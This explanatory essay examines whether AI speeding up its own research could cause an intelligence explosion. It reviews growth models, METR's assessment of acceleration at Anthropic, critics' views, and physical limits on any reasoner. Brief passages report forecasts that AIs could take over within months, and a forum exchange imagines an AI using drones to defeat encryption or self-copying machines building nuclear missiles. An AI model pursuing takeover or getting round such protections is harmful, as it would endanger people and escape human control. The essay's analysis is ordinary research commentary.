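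There are therefore two returns to research, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, as above, and 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22 for the latter. The capability estimate relies on time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that had still needed people. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to software.

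Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Slow efficiency growth was the more common obstacle. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. At the central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency by 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion.

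The capability figure seems too generous. It is based on the assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But the agents that failed on the two unpublished papers managed all the engineering, so task length doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Ord adds that a time horizon resembles the time between mistakes, so it could rise to infinity when a system becomes perfectly reliable at one fairly narrow kind of computer work.

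The model also leaves out experiments. All its compute goes to running AI researchers, so it omits the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Other simplifications bias the result in the opposite direction. Research judgement better than any human's counts only as greater efficiency, and AI never takes over the last of the tasks. Tadepalli acknowledges all these limitations, which mean that the 49% could be wrong in either direction.

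#### People who specify and check

Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human work will remain proportional to the size of the task. In this model, a task consists of many small decisions. A person has to specify the ones that are too new for the AI to guess, check the output, and correct mistakes. If each of these activities is needed for a constant share of the decisions, a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task.

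This is more or less true by assumption, as Liang acknowledges, and the simulations illustrate the model without testing it. Takeoff speed also depends most on the effort per decision. Suppose a person has to step in often enough that each stretch of unsupervised work has at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. That requires a check every four steps at 95% reliability per step, every 22 steps at 99%, and every 223 steps at 99.9%. Human effort stays proportional to the size of the task throughout, but each tenfold cut in the error rate, such as from 99% to 99.9% reliability, reduces that effort about tenfold. The proportionality would matter little to a company if one person could do the supervision that used to take a thousand.

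Liang's argument has more force for research that depends on a chain of new insights, each based on the results of the last. A million copies of an AI can't work on the tenth insight before one of them has had the ninth, so running the AIs faster would help but running more of them would not. In the growth equation, λ is close to zero for such research, and extra copies alone can't cause an explosion. It isn't obvious how much AI research is like this. Liang also exempts goals that people can state completely and a machine can check, such as reaching the same performance with less compute, and much efficiency work fits that description.

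### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by not modelling how people and AIs work together. They split the loop into three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research yields better algorithms. The strength of each link is how much the second quantity responds to a change in the first, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three strengths is greater than 1.

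They measure capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, the loop is strong enough for an explosion if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out, which is about 60% of what an explosion requires. They see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

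The threshold is hardly more certain than the estimate. If the returns to research were twice as high as assumed, the threshold would be 7.5%, and the loop would already have passed it. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth for AI training as a whole that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the highest implies nearly twice as many doublings a year as the lowest. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

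Even a correct estimate above the threshold wouldn't show how far the acceleration would go, because the links can weaken. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by 82%, and making it infinitely efficient only doubles it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine faced the same limit on a small scale. Other parts of the system are close to a natural limit. For example, a routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

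They expect larger gains where results take few resources to check, as in making a model run faster, than where they take many, as in finding a better architecture. Whole fields might differ in the same way, with AI becoming extremely good at optimising algorithms, at mathematics and at much of programming, while improving slowly at work that is harder to score. The loop of AI improving its own software would then accelerate without much benefit to the rest of the economy, at least at first.

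In practice, though, no company has a fixed stock of computers. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and those allow more experiments and larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops strengthen the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold when neither does alone. The economic loops are slower, because making chips and building data centres takes time, but they relieve the shortage of computing power that a σ below 1 would cause.

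Ord is sceptical that any measurement of this kind could confirm or rule out an explosion. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on all future returns, and weak returns now can be followed by strong ones later. Near the threshold, small differences lead to completely different outcomes, and measurements of AI ability are rough. A measurement above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Ord would also want to know how the measured value is changing and how short each cycle of improvement can get.

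### Generation time and infinite growth

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, and its solution reaches infinity in a finite time whenever *r* is above 1. In the example with an *r* of 1.2, that happens about 15 years after the AIs take over the research. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a new system can't do research until it is finished. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of rounds of improvement, each with its own generation time and gain in ability.

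He proves that ability can become infinite by some date only if two conditions both hold. The generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity.

Whether ability becomes infinite by some date depends almost entirely on how quickly the turns get shorter. If they take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite by any date, no matter how much each turn adds. If the turns shrink only slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 months, they take about 101 months in total. Gains of just 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would then be enough for ability to become infinite by the end of that time.

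Growth can be extremely fast and still stay finite. An AI that squares its ability every six months, starting from 2, would go to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within two years, and to a number with 309 digits after five. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but each generation still takes six months, so its ability is finite on every date. A milder case is growth of 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, which multiplies ability more than 300-fold in a year but never leads to infinity. In the smooth equations, such growth is a rare exception between steady exponential growth and infinity. Ord shows that it becomes the normal kind of acceleration once the loop has discrete turns.

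Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite the code around a language model in seconds, but he doubts that changing only that code would improve the system very much. Better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, takes months. AI could shorten it a lot, but would still need some minimum time to train each new model and test whether it was better. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for training on automatically checked answers.

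A minimum generation time may not matter for a long time. In the example with an *r* of 1.2, suppose each turn of the loop produces one doubling and no turn can take less than three months. The loop reaches that limit only after 20 doublings, when the software is a million times as efficient and 11 years have passed. With a much faster start, the limit would matter almost immediately.

If each turn multiplies ability by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

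1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work. The turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs.
3. The turns reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling, and growth slows and levels off.

Only the second phase is an acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also describes accelerating growth as always being part of an S-shaped curve. How dangerous or useful an explosion would be depends on how much faster the third phase is than the first and how long it lasts. Neither requires *r* to stay above 1 forever. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, and the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

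## Anthropic in 2026: an outside measurement of AI speeding up AI research

Growth models of AI research depend on figures that AI companies rarely publish, such as training efficiency and the computing used for experiments. In the autumn of 2026 METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, saw many of these figures at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

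### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training efficiency, compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It did not try out the unreleased models themselves.

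METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could say where Anthropic had removed material and whether its own conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are much the same quantities that the growth models lack.

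Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for a lot. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

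METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. None of this is a strong reason to think METR exaggerated the acceleration. Its estimate was higher than Anthropic's public estimate from August.

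### Twice the old rate on a capability index

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. An index of this kind has to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability simultaneously, rather like Elo ratings with benchmarks in place of opponents. Going from 50% to 75% on an easy test triples a model's odds of success, as does going from 5% to about 14% on a hard test. If the two tests separate strong models from weak ones equally well, both improvements count for the same number of points.

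Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

The confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the estimate also depends on what METR assumes about the spread of task difficulty. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

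Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which would mean that a year brings about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace instead of 23. METR suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. dprkay suspects that some of them are different versions of one pretrained model. If so, Anthropic did not repeat the slowest part of training for each one, and the short gaps between them overstate how quickly it produces new generations.

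Based partly on the hidden evidence, METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some team members disagreed even with this judgement.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the rate has risen to 1.3 times the old rate, AI adds only about a quarter of the old rate, and if it has tripled, AI adds about 1.6 times the old rate.

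METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, for which it had Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic was already adding compute before October 2025, so compute could explain a doubling in the pace of progress only if it had started growing faster. METR had expected little acceleration because progress depends heavily on compute and other kinds of research have diminishing returns. Something other than training compute therefore had to increase a lot, and the obvious candidate is the amount of work that AI does.

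But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

The pseudonymous forum user nostalgebraist offers a more specific alternative in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models caused that change, and Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in the same way until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's increase, because the assistants of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the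 same training method a year later.

This explanation fits the public data well. Epoch AI also finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration came largely from one very good idea and needn't continue. But the public can't test the explanation against the evidence that Anthropic removed, and METR, which saw that evidence, still attributed most of the current increase to AI.

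The scores may also reflect both a jump and a steeper trend. In a redrawn version of METR's graph, dprkay found that a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the scores quite well. METR argues against a jump alone because the newest models continue the steeper trend.

### Why surveys of employees are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff think AI far more than doubles their productivity. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

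Such a number is also hard to interpret. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, suggests one strict interpretation, that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood thought a gain of that size very unlikely.

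In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, presumably because much of the extra work was work people wouldn't have bothered with before.

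*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's follow-up to a September report of the same name, describes asking the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as a full team without agents, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is a hypothetical choice at a different company, so the match with the 1.7 calculated from METR's figures is probably a coincidence. But people are likely to exaggerate less when asked what they would sacrifice than when asked how much faster they feel.

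Counts of code raise the same difficulty. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

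The polls also matter for the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues estimated from companies' reports that each point on Epoch's index makes AI research about 9% more productive, which is 60% of what an explosion requires. Compounded over 29 points, that is about a 12-fold gain, which matches the result of the Slack polls. The match doesn't confirm either figure, because both rely on self-reports from companies and their employees. If the poll results are too high, the feedback loop probably has less than 60% of the strength an explosion requires.

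### Anthropic's own measures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It put the share that Claude either leads or collaborates on at over 90%, and the share that AI completes with full autonomy at zero.

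Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolates these data to near-complete automation by the end of 2027. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months was fast, but Anthropic has presumably handed over the easiest work first, so the next 25 percentage points may take longer.

Anthropic described its AI speedup more cautiously in public than in private. In August it wrote in its public risk report that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

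Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for automated research, so it could matter whether the figure is just below or just above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands under this policy.

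### What the doubling means for the objection

Taken at face value, METR's result counts against the simplest form of the objection, in which each improvement requires so much more search that progress slows down. Anthropic's progress has sped up even though many of the easy improvements must already have been found. One researcher explained to METR that writing the code for a single idea used to take one or two days, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they now test many more ideas. AI has therefore reduced the work of testing ideas as well as producing them, although running the experiments still takes time and resources.

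The evidence is strongest for tasks that are easy to check, because these are what the index measures. METR lists this focus among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Machines improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, so a company's scores on them could start rising twice as fast while its models' research judgement improves much more slowly. For example, the agents whose AI papers were rejected could do all the engineering. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' effects on the world.

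AI also still works mainly as an assistant. METR found that it can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". Human researchers therefore still choose most of the ideas, and AI helps them test those ideas much faster.

#### A doubled rate and a rising rate

A rate that has doubled once may not double again. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and gained 30 in the first year after AI began to help with research. The table shows four ways this could continue.

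| What happens after the first year | Time needed for each further 30 points | Total gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder faster than AI gets better | 25% longer each time | 74 points |
| The doubled rate lasts | 12 months | 90 points |
| Progress speeds up slowly | 10% less each time | 102 points |
| Progress speeds up quickly | half as long each time | no limit after two years |

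All four companies look the same at the end of the first year, and METR had about one year of data. Its result shows that AI probably makes research faster, but not whether AI's help keeps growing faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is what matters in the growth models. Answering that would take data from the second and third years.

Even a constant rate would be fast. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points on its index correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can do. If the rule holds for Anthropic's version, the time horizon doubles every four months at 15 points a year and about every two months at 29. So the second row of the table already represents exponential growth in task length.

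METR looked for reasons progress might soon slow and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This matters because a shortage of compute for experiments is the main obstacle in some growth models. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic removed the analysis, so outsiders can't judge it.

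### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Two months before METR's report, Naam, the technologist who debated the subject on Noahpinion, calculated that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies that a loop only about 1.7 times as strong would be enough.

Naam relies on OpenAI's data about real research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long each would take a person. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Benchmarks had suggested that one of OpenAI's models could reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, had forecast 11 hours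 by July.

Automating all of AI research would require AIs to complete many such tasks in a row. If each 15-minute step succeeds 86% of the time and one failure ruins the whole job, a two-hour job of eight steps succeeds 30% of the time and an eight-hour job of 32 steps less than 1%.

However, agents do better than multiplying the risks of failure would suggest, apparently because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. OpenAI's later report estimates that agents completed 13% of four- to eight-hour tasks on their own in March and 35% in October. For two- to four-hour tasks, the figure rose from 23% to 46%.

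Naam still has a good argument about reliability. In a follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The success rate on long tasks can double and still be well below 80%. Which figure matters more depends on how easy it is to spot failures. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is very useful if a person or a test can quickly spot its failures. Otherwise, researchers may spend more time finding them than the agent saves.

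His data do not contradict METR's estimate, since a tool that often needs help can still make its users much faster. They are stronger evidence against the next step, in which AIs take over the research altogether. OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

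### Ball's two kinds of recursion

Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, agrees that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this is unusual. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Examples of weak recursion include railways, which carried the materials for more railways, and software, which programmers have always used to write software. He sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion in METR's report but almost none of strong recursion, partly because people probably specified most of the "well-specified tasks".

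The distinction is useful for judging who is in control, but less useful for predicting how fast AI will progress, because progress could keep accelerating for some time with people still in charge. Ball himself says weak recursion could make the next year's progress faster than anything so far.

His point about money seems stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic's researchers also use compute to run AI models that write code, design experiments and produce training data. Every leading company has enormously increased this use of compute since METR's baseline period. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, also speaking for themselves, were sceptical. Between them, they criticised the report's lack of rigour, which they blamed largely on the redactions, and raised the role of spending on compute, which was growing even faster than Anthropic's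 capabilities.

OpenAI's figures show that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued, the cost would be more than 300 times as high within a year, which no company could afford unless prices fell steeply. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore have come from a rapid increase in spending that can't last. But AI is already good at making models cheaper to run, which would let companies buy the same help for less.

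### Forecasts made after the report

Others took METR's result as a sign that an intelligence explosion is near. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, now expects a superhuman AI researcher, able to do every part of AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, previously gave 2030 as his median. The group's members put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had thought benchmark progress this fast was about 4% likely. The group calculates that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of its original scenario.

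Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, expects very rapid progress very soon. According to thezvi, Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until they have much better alignment and security.

Zvi Mowshowitz, the independent writer of that newsletter, is a little less certain. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. METR's finding didn't surprise him, because he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying the same for months. He worries that some people are now overreacting.

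The AI Futures Project says that METR's report was the biggest single influence on its new forecasts. That is a lot of reliance on an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, though the forecasters do have other evidence and can fairly reply that METR saw more than it could publish. But moving a median from 2030 to 2027 also requires a view about how quickly AI will acquire "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas. Many of the forecasters regard this as the main remaining reason companies need human researchers. Anthropic's index hardly measures it, because the index scores answers to tasks that someone else has chosen.

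## Limits that remain for the best possible reasoner

Even if AI improves itself until no better reasoner is possible, as the boldest forecasters predict, it might still be unable to reach some goals that depend on information nobody can get in time or on calculations too long for any computer. Weather forecasting is the best-studied example. Meteorologists have long known the relevant physics, and they can check any forecast by waiting a few days. Yet most think nobody will ever forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead.

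### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

A weather forecasting program starts from measurements of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The measurements always contain small errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, these errors grow until the forecast is unrelated to the actual weather. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested how quickly such errors grow in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. The difference between two forecasts with slightly different starting points doubled about once a day.

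If errors of every size double once a day, halving the initial error lets a forecaster see one day further ahead. Measurements a million times as accurate halve the error about 20 times, which adds about 20 days, or 40 if errors double every two days. This is a small gain for such a large improvement, much like the 20 extra yes-or-no choices that a million-fold faster search could handle. But it has no upper limit, since each further million-fold improvement would add the same number of days again.

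Many meteorologists think the real atmosphere is worse than this, because small errors grow faster than large ones. A storm system lasts for days, but a cloud changes within minutes, so an error about a cloud takes very little time to double. Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, describe this with an equation for the size of the error, *E*:

(1/*E*) · d*E*/d*t* = *a* · *E*^(−*b*)

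The left side is the percentage growth rate, which rises without limit as *E* gets smaller. An error that starts at *E*₀ reaches its maximum size, defined as 1, after (1 − *E*₀^*b*)/(*a* · *b*) days. Even with a nearly perfect measurement, where *E*₀ is practically zero, this takes only about 1/(*a* · *b*) days. For an American forecasting model, Brisch and Kantz fitted *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.63, which gives a limit of about 15.9 days.

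With these numbers, the first halving of the error adds 5.6 days, the next 3.6, then 2.3, and so on. Infinitely many halvings add up to only 16 days, by the same kind of sum that fitted infinitely many doublings of computer speed into four years. The table assumes that today's errors start at a tenth of their maximum size.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days if all errors double daily | Extra days if small errors grow faster |
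|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| A million times | 19.9 | 3.7 |
| Perfect | no limit | 3.7 |

Brisch and Kantz took their data from the dots on another team's published graph, so their exact figure doesn't deserve much weight. Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They ran the European weather centre's model ten times from each of six dates, with differences in the starting conditions about as large as today's measurement errors. The forecasts became as different as they could get after 10 to 12 days. With starting differences a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. One of these runs forecast extreme cold across most of the United States 15 days ahead, in early January 2016, but the cold came to northern Europe instead.

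The differences appeared first where it was raining, then spread through whole storms, and after three days they could appear anywhere in the middle latitudes. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and calculated that even better measurements would extend forecasts by perhaps only hours or minutes. Smaller weather systems become unpredictable sooner, in under three days for anything less than 200 km across.

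Useful forecasts of daily weather reached about seven days ahead in the late 1980s and about ten days ahead 30 years later. Forecasters gained those three days with enormously faster computers and many more satellites, in a field where forecasts are very easy to check. Zhang and colleagues think up to five more days are possible.

The two-week figure is an average, and *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) points out that chaos sometimes ruins a forecast much sooner. The figure also applies to the weather on a particular day, so forecasters can sometimes say something useful about broad patterns or the chances of unusual weather further ahead.

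#### Whether the limit is really two weeks

Vonich and Hakim dispute the usual limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Using the actual weather of 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions of the weather model GraphCast to make its forecasts match what had happened. All 732 forecasts improved, with 86% less error on average after ten days. In a smaller set with longer adjustments, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. The adjusted starting conditions contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather they had to reproduce, so the method couldn't simply store that weather in them.

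The adjustments seem to have corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The method also can't be used for real forecasts, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

AI weather models may also be the wrong tool for finding this limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such models do not reproduce the very fast growth of tiny errors because their training data leave out small, quick processes. In a simplified atmosphere, AI trained on complete data did reproduce this growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. The models do well because they learn how small processes usually affect large ones without following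 each cloud.

The success of AI weather models is also a reason to be cautious about claims of impossibility. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one earlier estimate implied that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based programs on many measures. They do this by predicting large weather systems and ignoring details, and their forecasts are still useful for only about nine or ten days. The two-week limit on forecasting could turn out to be a month, but it would have to be wrong by far more than that for a perfect reasoner to predict whether it will rain on a particular day a year from now.

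### Go and unbreakable codes

Better measurements don't help with Go, because both players can already see the whole board. In an online exchange with Gwern Branwen about *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a complexity researcher with the username lazygraduatestudent said that a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy might not have time before the end of the universe to work out who would win from a random position if both sides played perfectly.

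The standard Go board allows about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A method that examined only the square root of that number would still examine more positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody has proved that a much better shortcut doesn't exist, but it seems unlikely that anyone will find one.

AI programs' inability to solve Go doesn't help human players, who can't solve it either. The programs beat the best players with good judgement and a limited search. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that by 2018 even a person working with a program no longer played better than the program alone.

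Codes protect people better. lazygraduatestudent imagined two people with simple devices that can only write and encrypt text, joined by a wire. To read their messages, an AI would have to break the code or get at one of the devices. Branwen replied that real spies do get at the devices, and that an AI could send a drone to listen to the keyboard. That is a real risk, but an AI that needs a drone isn't omnipotent, and its opponents know what they have to guard. They would also have to choose the code carefully, because a large quantum computer could break RSA, the code in lazygraduatestudent's example.

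### Experiments that take as long as they take

Sometimes the information an AI needs doesn't exist yet. Suppose it designs a drug and wants to know what happens to people who take it for five years. A five-year trial with 10,000 patients gives 50,000 patient-years of evidence. The AI could collect the same amount in a month from 600,000 patients, but none of them would have taken the drug for more than a month.

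Doctors often look for early signs, such as lower blood pressure, that predict later health. But it first takes long studies to establish that the sign predicts the result. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) applies this to technology in general. New machines and medicines need tests on real physical and biological systems, and faster thinking doesn't make those systems react faster. The essay argues that simulations can't replace most of these tests because they would take far too much computing. This seems too pessimistic. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most proteins well, even though exact simulation of how they fold is extremely hard. It learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked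 out in laboratories over several decades. A model can replace a great many future experiments, but it has to learn from earlier ones.

Intelligence can also reduce the number of rounds of testing. A company that tests three drugs one after another, for five years each, and succeeds with the last has spent 15 years. An AI that chose the right one first, or tested all three at once, would need five. It couldn't finish in one year unless it found a reliable early sign of whether a drug works.

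Building factories and gathering materials also take time. In the comments on the essay, one reader imagined machines that copy themselves every 100 seconds and build a million nuclear missiles within hours, using uranium from the sea. A second reader replied that seawater contains very little uranium. This reader's total was ten times too high, but the underlying figures imply that one bomb would take nearly 2 cubic kilometres of water, and a million bombs about half of the Mediterranean. The first reader then suggested that the AI could pick a different weapon, which is a fair answer, but that weapon would also need materials and testing.

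#### Heylighen's brain in a vat

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen goes further and argues that intelligence develops through constant, detailed interaction with the world, in which an agent acts, observes what happens and corrects itself. A program that rewrote its own code in isolation would have nothing to correct itself against. Heylighen therefore expects superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the Global Brain.

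AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, is a counterexample to Heylighen's argument, but in a narrow field. The argument seems right for medicine and politics, where nobody has a complete set of rules. AI weather models also need measurements of the current atmosphere, which no amount of reasoning could supply.

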